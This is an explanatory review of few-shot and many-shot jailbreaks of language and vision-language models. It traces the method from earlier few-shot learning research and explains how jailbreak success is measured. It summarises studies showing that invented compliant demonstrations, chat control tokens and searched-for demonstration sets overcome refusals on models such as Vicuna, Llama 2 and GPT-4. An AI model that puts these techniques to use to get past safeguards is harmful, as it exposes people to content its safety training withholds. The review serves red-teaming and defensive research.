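# Few-shot jailbreaks of multimodal AI models: origins, mechanism, evidence and defences

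## What are few-shot prompting, jailbreaks and multimodal models?

A few-shot jailbreak gets an AI model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker writes a prompt that opens with a handful of invented exchanges, in which an assistant answers harmful requests without objection, and ends with the real request. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer it. Attackers first used the method on text-only models, but it also works, to varying degrees, on multimodal models, which take images, audio or video as well as text.

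### A chat is one long text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, it computes the probability of each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then, for a chat model, on conversations.

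A chat model still only continues text. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes how a chat becomes a text to continue. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", and some content. A template joins the messages into a single sequence, with control tokens to mark who is speaking. For many models, it then adds a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model writes what comes next. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

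The sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines it in *Context windows* as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Each turn of a conversation takes up more of it. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so one million tokens is about 2,500 pages, enough for a great many invented exchanges.

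The model itself keeps no memory between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude, tells them to send the whole conversation each time, though a newer option, still in beta, stores it for them briefly. The guide adds that programmers may write earlier assistant turns themselves, as "synthetic assistant messages". For example, a company that wants replies in a fixed format can write two or three earlier replies in that format. A prompt can therefore contain assistant turns the model never wrote, and the template formats them exactly as it formats real ones.

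Someone who can only use a chat website cannot fill in the assistant's turns this way, but can type an imaginary dialogue into a single user message. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) built test prompts of both kinds, some with the model's real role markers and some with made-up ones.

### Three rhymes and a plain question

Suppose a prompt contains three invented exchanges between a user and an assistant. The user first asks how long to boil an egg, and the assistant replies, "Six minutes leaves the yolk still runny; ten will set it, firm and sunny." The user then asks why the sky is blue, and the assistant replies, "The air sends blue light far and wide, so blue arrives from every side." Finally, the user asks what bees do in winter, and the assistant replies, "They huddle close around their queen and live on honey till it's green." After these exchanges,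 the user asks a plain question about when to plant tulips.

If a prompt contains three assistant turns in couplets followed by a gardening question, a capable model will most likely answer with another couplet, such as "Plant the bulbs before the snow, and in the spring you'll see them grow," even though nobody asked for verse. After three couplets, a fourth is a far more probable continuation than a paragraph of gardening advice. The examples don't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while they stay in the prompt, and the same model answers in prose in a new chat without them.

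Each invented exchange is a demonstration, or shot, which pairs an input with a response that the prompt presents as the model's own. The tulip question is the target query, the one the model is meant to answer. Few-shot prompting places a handful of demonstrations before the target query. Many-shot prompting uses dozens to hundreds and needs a long context window. Both rely on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or behaviour from the prompt alone. In Ackerman and Panickssery's example, a model given a list of English words paired with their French equivalents will translate the next English word without being instructed to.

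Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) express this in notation in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. The demonstrations form a context C = ((x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)), where each x is an input, each y is the response paired with it and k is the number of demonstrations (3 in the rhyme example). Given a target query xₜ, the model draws its answer from the probability distribution P(y | C, xₜ). Whoever writes the prompt chooses C but doesn't change the model's weights, which fix P.

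### Refusal, and how a jailbreak gets round it

A model trained only on raw text has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one through safety training, and Ackerman and Panickssery name the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights so that the model reproduces the assistant's side of example conversations, including some in which the assistant declines. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. In both methods, text in the assistant role usually shows a model following instructions within limits on harmful output, while text in the user role can contain anything, including harmful requests.

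Safety training therefore gives the model a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests, but does not guarantee that it will. The model produces a refusal as it produces any other text, by continuing what is in its context. After training, when a harmful request is followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the most likely next words are a polite refusal. Other text in the context can change which words are most likely, as the couplets did. Many products also use separate filters to screen the request or the reply.

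A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), treats the attacker's task as an optimisation problem in which the output should be as harmful as possible while the input's visible toxicity stays below a threshold, so that it passes a filter. Few-shot jailbreaks fit the first part of this definition better than the second, because in their simplest form the demonstrations are openly harmful. Zhang and colleagues drop the toxicity condition and define the task as finding the context C that makes a harmful answer to a fixed query most probable. The prompt about eggs and tulips would become a few-shot jailbreak if its rhymes were replaced with compliant answers to harmful requests.

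Security researchers use "threat model" to mean a set of assumptions about an attacker's aims and powers. In the usual threat model for jailbreaks, the attacker writes the prompt but cannot change the AI model's weights. This excludes anyone who retrains an open model to stop refusing. Liu and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box attackers, who can also inspect the model's internal calculations.

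An attacker with only black-box access can use plain demonstrations, since they are just text and pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that pushes a model towards a chosen output. Computing one directly normally requires access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues got round this by computing perturbations on an open model, MiniGPT-4, and then using them against two closed ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An experiment that combines demonstrations with perturbations therefore assumes a more skilled attacker than one that uses demonstrations alone, even if neither changes the target's weights.

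### How an image becomes tokens

A vision-language model is a multimodal model limited to images and text. Liu and colleagues describe the typical design as three connected parts. An encoder turns the picture into a compact set of numerical features. An interface, often a small trained component called a projector, converts those features into embeddings, the kind of number lists a language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes a single sequence of embeddings, some from words and others from pieces of the picture. Some newer designs skip the separate encoder and use one shared vocabulary of tokens for text, images and video from the start.

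Anthropic cuts an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each square as one visual token, rounding up at the edges. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* gives a similar figure for an image of that size, multiplying 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches by 1.2 to get 1,229 tokens. Larger images may have to be scaled down first. In Anthropic's own example, a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels would take 2,145 tokens, so the software shrinks it to fit the limit of 1,568 for Anthropic's standard models.

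Token use hardly matters for few-shot prompting, since eight demonstrations with one 1,024-pixel image each need about 11,000 visual tokens, roughly one per cent of a million-token window. The chat format also accommodates these demonstrations. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that images can go before, after or between stretches of text in a user's message. A demonstration for a vision-language model can consist of a photograph of a bicycle, the question "What is this?" and an invented reply in rhyme.

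### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a response judged harmful. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for particular phrases, or another language model, such as GPT-5, which Zhang and colleagues used.

Two choices made before any attack begins can change this number a lot, as a hypothetical example shows. A tester sends a model 100 requests. Half are serious, such as requests for help with a violent crime, and half are mild, such as requests for personal financial advice that the developer's policy restricts. The tester grades each response on the five-level scale from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well automated judges perform. Level 1 is an outright refusal, 2 an indirect refusal, 3 partial compliance, 4 compliance with reservations and 5 full compliance.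 The serious requests produce 34, 6, 4, 3 and 3 responses at levels 1 to 5, and the mild ones produce 6, 4, 8, 12 and 20.

| What the judge counts as harmful | Grave requests only | Mild requests only | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything short of an outright refusal (level 2 and up) | 32% | 88% | 60% |
| Partial compliance or more (level 3 and up) | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Full compliance only (level 5) | 6% | 40% | 23% |

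The model and its 100 responses are the same throughout, yet the tester could truthfully publish any figure in the table.

Real test sets have this problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier jailbreak study, which had reported success rates of 31% to 52% with no attack. Some turned out to be innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two did not break it. The 13 categories in the main benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used include legal, financial and health advice as well as malware and physical harm, so their headline rates are averages over very different kinds of request.

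Judges also make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how these affect the reported success rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Suppose two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones for the first model, the expected reported rate is 46%. If those shares are 90% and 30% for the second, the expected reported rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the second model is less safe, although the two are equally safe.

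*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four automated judges with human labels on responses to attacks, and finds that the judges' accuracy is close to chance when the sample contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This somewhat overstates how often judges err, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge classifies correctly. Still, the errors changed the study's ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

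Disagreement between judges is further evidence of this. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recently released judges differed by about 30% in their success rates for the same models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds only moderate correlation between judges on individual responses.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so counting the best of many attempts gives far higher rates than counting a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each without any jailbreak, using a setting that makes its output more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

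The best way to measure the effect of a few-shot attack is to compare the same model's responses with and without the demonstrations, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts. Even that comparison can mislead if the demonstrations change the style of the responses, since a judge may make more mistakes on one style than on another.

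## How did few-shot learning become a matter of writing a prompt?

Researchers worked on few-shot learning for years before anyone did it by writing a prompt. It meant teaching a program a new task from a few examples, and the task was usually to recognise a new kind of object in pictures. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) noted that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture in a book, while the best image classifiers of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples.

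### Few-shot learning before GPT-3

The standard test is called "N-way, K-shot" classification. A program gets K labelled pictures of each of N new classes and has to sort further pictures into those classes. In five-way, one-shot classification, the program gets a total of five labelled pictures.

Vinyals and colleagues built a network that takes the labelled pictures, which they called the support set, as part of its input. To classify a new picture, the network compares it with every picture in the set and takes a weighted vote:

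ŷ = Σᵢ a(x̂, xᵢ) yᵢ

Here x̂ is the new picture, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th example and its label, and a(x̂, xᵢ) is a weight that grows with the similarity between the two pictures. The weights add up to 1. Suppose the support set holds one tulip, one rose and one daisy, and their weights for a new picture are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network then gives "tulip" a probability of 70%. In a five-way, one-shot test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this method reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for a method that used a standard classifier's features.

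The network's weights stay fixed when it is given new classes. All the training happens beforehand, on many small practice tasks that have the same form as the test. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced a method called MAML, which instead changes the weights slightly for each new task. It uses a step such as θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the error on the few examples and α is the step size. Training adjusts the starting weights so that one or a few such steps are enough.

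Both methods need training designed for few-shot learning, but Matching Networks already take labelled examples as input, much as a prompted model does. They compute P(ŷ | x̂, S), the probability of a label given the new picture and the support set S. Zhang and colleagues use the same form of expression for jailbreaks, P(y | C, xₜ), with demonstrations in place of labelled pictures.

### What GPT-3 changed

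In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that a large enough language model could learn from a few examples without any training designed for the purpose. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters (weights), only to predict the next token of ordinary text. They then gave it its tasks in the prompt, in three settings:

- In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations.
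- In the one-shot setting, it contains an instruction and one demonstration.
- In the few-shot setting, it contains as many demonstrations as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens.

None of the three changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, does change them, and it typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each task.

Brown and colleagues attribute the ability to repetition in ordinary text. A single passage, such as a vocabulary list or a page of sums, sometimes repeats a small task many times. A model predicts the end of such a passage better if it picks up the pattern from the beginning. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had shown the ability only weakly. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while GPT-3 reached 29.9% with demonstrations.

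How much demonstrations helped depended heavily on the task, as four of GPT-3's results show.

| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Winograd | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 88.3% | 89.7% | 88.6% |

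GPT-3's accuracy on LAMBADA fell with one demonstration, but with several it rose well above its level with none. Each demonstration was a passage with its last word left blank, followed by the missing word. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model needs several examples to recognise this pattern. Once recognised, the pattern shows that the answer is exactly one word, which the passage alone does not. On Winograd, where GPT-3 already did well without demonstrations, adding them made no clear difference.

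Brown and colleagues also trained eight models of different sizes, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy often widened as models grew. On LAMBADA, the few-shot format raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 points and lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to beat BERT-Large, an earlier model that researchers had fine-tuned on 125,000 examples.

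### Wrong answers in the right format

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by putting wrong answers in the demonstrations.

Suppose a prompt contains restaurant reviews with reversed labels. "The soup was cold" is labelled "positive", "Best bread in town" is labelled "negative", and "We waited an hour" is labelled "positive". The target query is "The waiter was charming". If the model learned the task from these pairs, it should answer "negative", or at least do badly over many such queries.

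Min and colleagues found that few-shot prompting mostly did not depend on correct labels in the demonstrations. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, in two ways each, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They also tested two of the models with every label wrong. In three of four comparisons, these demonstrations still gave at least 92% of the improvement that correctly labelled ones gave. In the fourth, accuracy dropped by nearly 10 points but remained above the level without demonstrations.

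Other changes lowered accuracy more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When they broke the format by listing inputs without labels or labels without inputs, the model did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. In one set-up, random sentences paired with random labels from the right set kept 95% of the improvement from demonstrations, because each input still had a label.

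Min and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned in training to distinguish good reviews from bad ones. The demonstrations brought out this ability by showing the kind of text to classify and the form the answer should take.

The result has limits. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points, and Min and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues in which systematically reversed labels substantially hurt performance. Min and colleagues' own tasks all had short answers from a fixed set of options. They suspected that correct answers in the examples might also matter little for free-form writing, which jailbreaks usually request, but they did not test this.

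### Frozen and Flamingo

A year after GPT-3, researchers at DeepMind extended few-shot prompting to pictures with a system called Frozen, described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021). They kept the weights of a seven-billion-parameter language model fixed and trained only an image encoder, on about three million captioned pictures. The encoder turns each picture into two embeddings. Although training used one picture at a time, the finished system accepted several pictures mixed with text in any order, so a prompt could contain demonstrations with pictures.

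On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Frozen answered 29.5% correctly with no demonstrations, 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues also trained a blind version, which received only black images. Its score rose from 26.2% to 33.5% with one demonstration, a slightly larger gain than Frozen's, but was 33.3% with four. The first demonstration therefore probably helped mostly through its text, perhaps by showing what a short answer looks like. The pictures seem to have added to the gain only when there were more demonstrations. In *Towards Multimodal In-Context Learning for Vision & Language Models*, Doveh, Perek and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that much of the gain in later tests may come from matching the output format.

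Frozen was also much less accurate than the best few-shot learners of its day. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues gave it pictures of two kinds of object under invented names, such as "dax" and "blicket", and asked it to name a new picture. The pictures came from miniImageNet, a dataset that Vinyals and colleagues had created for Matching Networks. With five pictures of each object, Frozen was right 58.9% of the time, while a simplified form of MAML reached 84.2%. The older methods were built for this task, but people could give Frozen a different one just by writing a new prompt.

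*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, describes a much stronger system, whose largest version has 80 billion parameters. A Flamingo prompt is a series of pictures, each followed by its text and a marker that closes the pair. The prompt ends with a new picture, and the model writes the missing text. For example, two photographs of birds captioned "A robin, on a fence" and "A heron, in a pond" could precede a photograph of a gull. The examples would show the model both the task and the caption format to copy.

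Alayrac and colleagues credit much of this ability to the training data, which included text and pictures from about 43 million web pages, kept in their original order. When they trained a smaller Flamingo model without these pages, its overall score with four demonstrations fell from 70.7 to 53.4. No training sequence from the web pages contained more than five pictures, but the models still benefited from prompts with up to 32.

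On VQAv2, the largest Flamingo model scored 56.3% with no image demonstrations, 63.1% with four and 67.6% with 32. The prompt for the first result included two text-only examples, so that score is not quite zero-shot. Larger models again gained more from additional demonstrations. Across 16 tasks, Flamingo with 32 demonstrations beat the best fine-tuned systems on six, using roughly a thousandth as much task-specific data.

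### From dozens of demonstrations to thousands

GPT-3's context window held about a hundred demonstrations at most. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) describes tests of small models with up to 2,000 demonstrations, but adding more did not always improve scores. On six of ten datasets, OPT-350M, which has 350 million parameters, scored best with a single demonstration.

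By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process a million tokens, and researchers could run the same test on a far more capable model. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports significant gains on a wide variety of tasks when the number of demonstrations increased from a few to hundreds or thousands. With about 1,000 translation examples in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed Google Translate in Kurdish and Tamil, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds of examples in prompts can significantly boost LLM performance, study finds*.

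Agarwal and colleagues also found that hundreds of consistent demonstrations can override biases from a model's original training, which a few cannot do. This qualifies Min and colleagues' finding that a model given 16 demonstrations can largely ignore labels that contradict what it already knows. The tendency to refuse comes from safety training instead, so the result does not show that demonstrations can override refusals, but it makes this plausible.

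*Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports tests of prompts with pictures, using up to almost 2,000 demonstrations. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved log-linearly on nine of ten datasets, meaning that each doubling of the number of demonstrations added about the same number of points. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 64% between 10 and 20 demonstrations, it would reach about 68% at 40 and 72% at 80. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved on most datasets, but less steadily. Two models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from the demonstrations. A model therefore has to be able to use the demonstrations as well as fit them in its context window.

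### What attackers inherited

GPT-3, Frozen and Flamingo, as tested, had no safety training that taught them to refuse requests, and none of this research set out to defeat refusals. Alayrac and colleagues did warn that a model this easy to adapt makes malicious uses easier as well as beneficial ones. Once developers had trained chat models to refuse, attackers could keep the same prompt format and change only the content of the example responses. Min and colleagues argue that demonstrations mainly bring out abilities a model already has. If they are right, attackers did not need to teach the model anything difficult, because the examples could draw out harmful answers that it is able to write but normally refuses to give.

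Attackers also measured progress as few-shot researchers had, by plotting the success rate against the number of demonstrations. On harmless tasks, accuracy barely rose after eight demonstrations in Min and colleagues' tests, dipped before it climbed on LAMBADA, and kept rising into the hundreds of demonstrations for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A jailbreak that fails with four demonstrations might therefore still work with 40, and testing only one number of demonstrations can miss this.

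Results also depend on which demonstrations a prompt contains and on their order. Min and colleagues cite several papers from 2021 that found few-shot prompting brittle, including one by Lu and colleagues on the order of the demonstrations. Later work on vision-language models found a bias towards the demonstrations nearest the end of the prompt. For this reason, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, placed the pictures most similar to the target query last.

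The evidence that variety matters is weaker. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues report that Frozen learned an invented name better from different pictures of an object than from one picture repeated, but with five pictures the gap was small (58.9% against 58.5%). It was somewhat larger when they used the objects' real names (66% against 63.7%). An attacker can adjust both the order and the variety of the demonstrations. This also makes a failed attack hard to interpret, because the same demonstrations might succeed in a different order.

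## Who first used demonstrations to jailbreak language models?

Later papers trace few-shot jailbreaks to two works from 2023. In May, *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha et al., 2023) described "few-shot hacking", an attack that puts misleading examples into a prompt but does not aim to defeat refusals. In October, *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and Wang, 2023) showed that a few invented examples of compliance could overcome a chat model's refusals.

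### Few-shot hacking

Rao and colleagues studied applications in which a developer gives a language model a fixed prompt, such as an instruction to translate English into Spanish, and a user supplies the text to work on. They define a jailbreak as any case where an attacker's text makes the model do something other than the developer's task. In one of their examples, a user of the Spanish translator types an English sentence asking for a translation into Hindi. The application should translate that sentence into Spanish. If it answers in Hindi, it counts as jailbroken, although the output is harmless.

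In few-shot hacking, the attacker's text contains several examples with wrong answers. Rao and colleagues illustrate it with a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. The examples label a compliment "negative" and a hateful remark "positive", followed by a friendly sentence with no label. If the model continues the pattern, it wrongly labels that sentence "negative". The attack diverts the model from its task but does not extract a forbidden answer, because safety training does not teach models to refuse to label friendly sentences. The diversion may also have been weak, since mislabelled examples had mostly failed to mislead the models that Min and colleagues tested a year earlier.

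Rao and colleagues wrote 55 attacks of many types, drawing on examples from Twitter and online videos. Some aimed to produce harmful content, for example by presenting a harmful request as a programming task. The attacks targeted translation, summarisation, code generation and hate speech detection. The models included OPT and BLOOM, large open models not trained to refuse requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. Human raters checked a sample of 800 attempts on four of the models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacks diverted the model from its task 34% of the time and achieved the attacker's aim 18% of the time. On OPT, the figures were 58% and 11%, so the attacks often disrupted the task without achieving the attacker's aim. These rates combine all types of attack, so they don't show how well few-shot hacking worked.

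Automated judges were already unreliable. Rao and colleagues used both GPT-4 and a set of simple programs to judge whether each output still followed the developer's task. Their counts imply that the two methods agreed on only 61% of about 33,700 outputs. Some of the attacks also worked on GPT-4 when it was the judge.

### The In-Context Attack

GPT-3 had made few-shot learning familiar. Wei, Wang and Wang, at Peking University, reasoned that if a model can learn a task from a few demonstrations, it might learn to comply with harmful requests in the same way. Their In-Context Attack is the simplest form of few-shot jailbreak. The demonstrations can cover quite different subjects from the target query, so an attacker can reuse one set on other queries and models.

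Wei and colleagues tested the attack on three open chat models of about seven billion parameters each: Vicuna from an academic group, Llama 2 Chat from Meta, and Falcon Instruct from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The test requests came from AdvBench, a collection of several hundred harmful requests used in many jailbreak papers. For the demonstrations, they picked ten requests at random and prepared harmful answers to them. They did this three times and averaged the results. Two automated checks judged each response, one by searching for stock refusal phrases and the other by using a language model. A person settled the disagreements, which arose in fewer than 3% of cases.

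| Demonstrations in the prompt | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Falcon-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 47% |
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 97% |
| 5 | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 64% | 5% | 100% |

Falcon complied with almost half of the requests before any attack, and a single demonstration removed nearly all its remaining refusals. The attack's success rate on Vicuna rose with each increase in the number of demonstrations. Llama 2 refused every request until the prompt contained ten demonstrations, and then answered one in twenty. With five demonstrations, the average over the three models is 47%, but their individual rates differ widely. The paper's introduction presents a rise from 17% to 47% as Vicuna's, but in its results these figures are the three-model averages.

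Later work cites a steeper rise on Vicuna, from about 1% to 87% with ten demonstrations. That figure comes from a later version of the paper, which was revised several times before it appeared in a journal. The references of *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) date the journal version to 2026. The size of the effect differs between the two versions, but in both, Vicuna refuses nearly every request without demonstrations and answers most of them after ten.

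Wei and colleagues compared their method with GCG, a well-known attack that computes a string of characters to append to a harmful request. GCG had higher success rates, 95% on Vicuna and 38% on Llama 2, but it needed access to the model's weights and about 1,500 times as much computation. Its strings also look like gibberish, which makes them easy to catch. A filter can measure a prompt's perplexity (how improbable the text is according to a language model) and block anything above a threshold. Such a filter cut GCG's success rate to zero on all three models.

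The filter had no effect on the In-Context Attack, because the demonstrations are ordinary prose. On a logarithmic scale, prompts with five demonstrations had an average perplexity of 1.35, compared with 3.36 for the harmful requests alone and 6.53 for GCG's prompts. Wei and colleagues therefore call their attack stealthy, which is true only against filters that look for strange text. A filter that checks what a prompt is about could detect the demonstrations, because they are openly harmful.

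A small experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that the model copies the form of the example answers, including their length. Earlier jailbreaks had often worked by getting a model to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, on the theory that it would then go on to answer. Wei and colleagues shortened each answer in their demonstrations to such a phrase, and the model produced the phrase and stopped, without giving any harmful content. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from showing what form an answer should take.

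The same paper also tried the reverse, putting demonstrations of refusal into the prompt as a defence.

### Dividing the credit

Anil, Durmus and colleagues extended few-shot jailbreaking to hundreds of demonstrations in their 2024 paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They write that Rao and colleagues "proposed" the few-shot attack and that Wei and colleagues "studied" it. In an earlier version, from April 2024, they said only that both groups had explored it.

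The later wording gives Rao and colleagues too much credit for the jailbreak and Wei and colleagues too little. By Anil and colleagues' own definition, a few-shot jailbreak contains requests that the model would normally refuse, and Rao and colleagues' example of few-shot hacking contains none. They deserve credit for naming the use of misleading examples and classifying it among known attacks. Wei and colleagues used examples to overcome refusals and measured how success changed with the number of examples. Research on multimodal models builds mainly on Wei and colleagues' work. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, take from it the idea that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that demonstrations shift the balance between them.

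Neither group can safely claim to have been first. In July 2023, between the two papers, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested a large set of jailbreaks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in *Jailbroken*. (This is a different Wei.) Most of the attacks they describe rely on instructions or on disguising the request, for example by encoding it. But a revised version of Rao and colleagues' paper lists an attack called "few_shot_json" among those in *Jailbroken*, which suggests that someone had put examples into a jailbreak prompt before October. *Jailbroken* did not allow attackers to alter the message history, so they must have typed any examples into an ordinary message.

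Users had also been sharing jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT's release, and Rao and colleagues collected some attacks from there. The first person to try harmful demonstrations may have been an anonymous user who never wrote a paper.

### Llama holds out

Llama 2's near-perfect score against the In-Context Attack suggested that good safety training might be enough to stop it. In the workshop paper *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) likewise found that plain demonstrations worked on Vicuna-7B and on Starling-7B, another open chat model, but failed on the Llama models. Adding the chat template's control tokens made the attack more successful on Vicuna and Starling.

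Xhonneux and colleagues also looked for effects too small to show up in an attack success rate. For example, if demonstrations raise the chance of a harmful answer a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with 50 requests will almost certainly record 0% both times. They therefore read the probabilities directly from the model, and found that demonstrations made harmful answers more likely on the Llama models too. The probability levelled off as they added more demonstrations, and they concluded that these models were safe even with a very large number. Anil and colleagues, however, reported that on other models the attack kept getting stronger as the number of demonstrations rose into the hundreds.

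These experiments don't explain the difference between model families, because none of them separated the effect of safety training from that of the other differences between the models. Meta had put Llama 2 Chat through several rounds of red teaming, in which people try to break a model so that further training can correct the failures they find, and this probably made it harder to jailbreak. But Starling's developers had also used reinforcement learning to make it harmless as well as helpful, and plain demonstrations still broke it, so safety training was evidently not enough by itself.

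### Choosing the demonstrations by computer

The conclusion that Llama was safe applied only to the demonstrations that researchers had tried. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for more effective ones. They first confirmed that plain demonstrations almost never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then added the target model's control tokens to the demonstrations, as Xhonneux and colleagues did, and used a program to search a large pool for a combination that made the model more likely to begin a compliant answer.

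The results below are for 50 requests from AdvBench and were scored with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Before each attack, Zheng and colleagues removed any demonstration that contained the same request, so that the target model could not copy the answer.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, control tokens only | Llama-2-7B-Chat, control tokens and search |
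|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 58% |
| 4 | 26% | 96% |
| 8 | 38% | 96% |

The search alone did not break Llama 2, but it was very effective when combined with the control tokens. Four demonstrations succeeded on 26% of requests when chosen at random and on 96% when chosen by the search. A model's resistance to one set of demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another set of the same size. Ordinary few-shot prompting was already unreliable because its results depended on the choice and order of examples, and an attacker could exploit this.

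The attacker has to do more work for this result. With Zheng and colleagues' settings, one run of the search tries about a thousand combinations. The search also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which a chat website does not show. This is more access than the In-Context Attack needs, but less than GCG, which uses gradients. The headline rates also allow three restarts per request, so the gap between the 96% and Wei and colleagues' 5% should not be attributed entirely to better demonstrations. The fairer baseline is Zheng and colleagues' own near-zero result with plain demonstrations.

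Among the other models they tested, either change alone brought the attack's success rate close to 100% on Starling, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and OpenChat-3.5. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's newer model, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but only with both changes together and more demonstrations than Llama 2 required. Hua and Wei (2025), in *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking*, say it needed up to 32 demonstrations on Llama 3 and consider this the method's main weakness, since so many demonstrations take up a lot of context.

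Zheng and colleagues also attacked a November 2023 version of GPT-4, a much larger closed model. A single plain demonstration gave a success rate of 40%, and a single optimised one gave 84%. Some of the 40% may have come from the rest of the prompt, which used a modified template from an earlier jailbreak. The reported results don't include a run with that template and no demonstrations.

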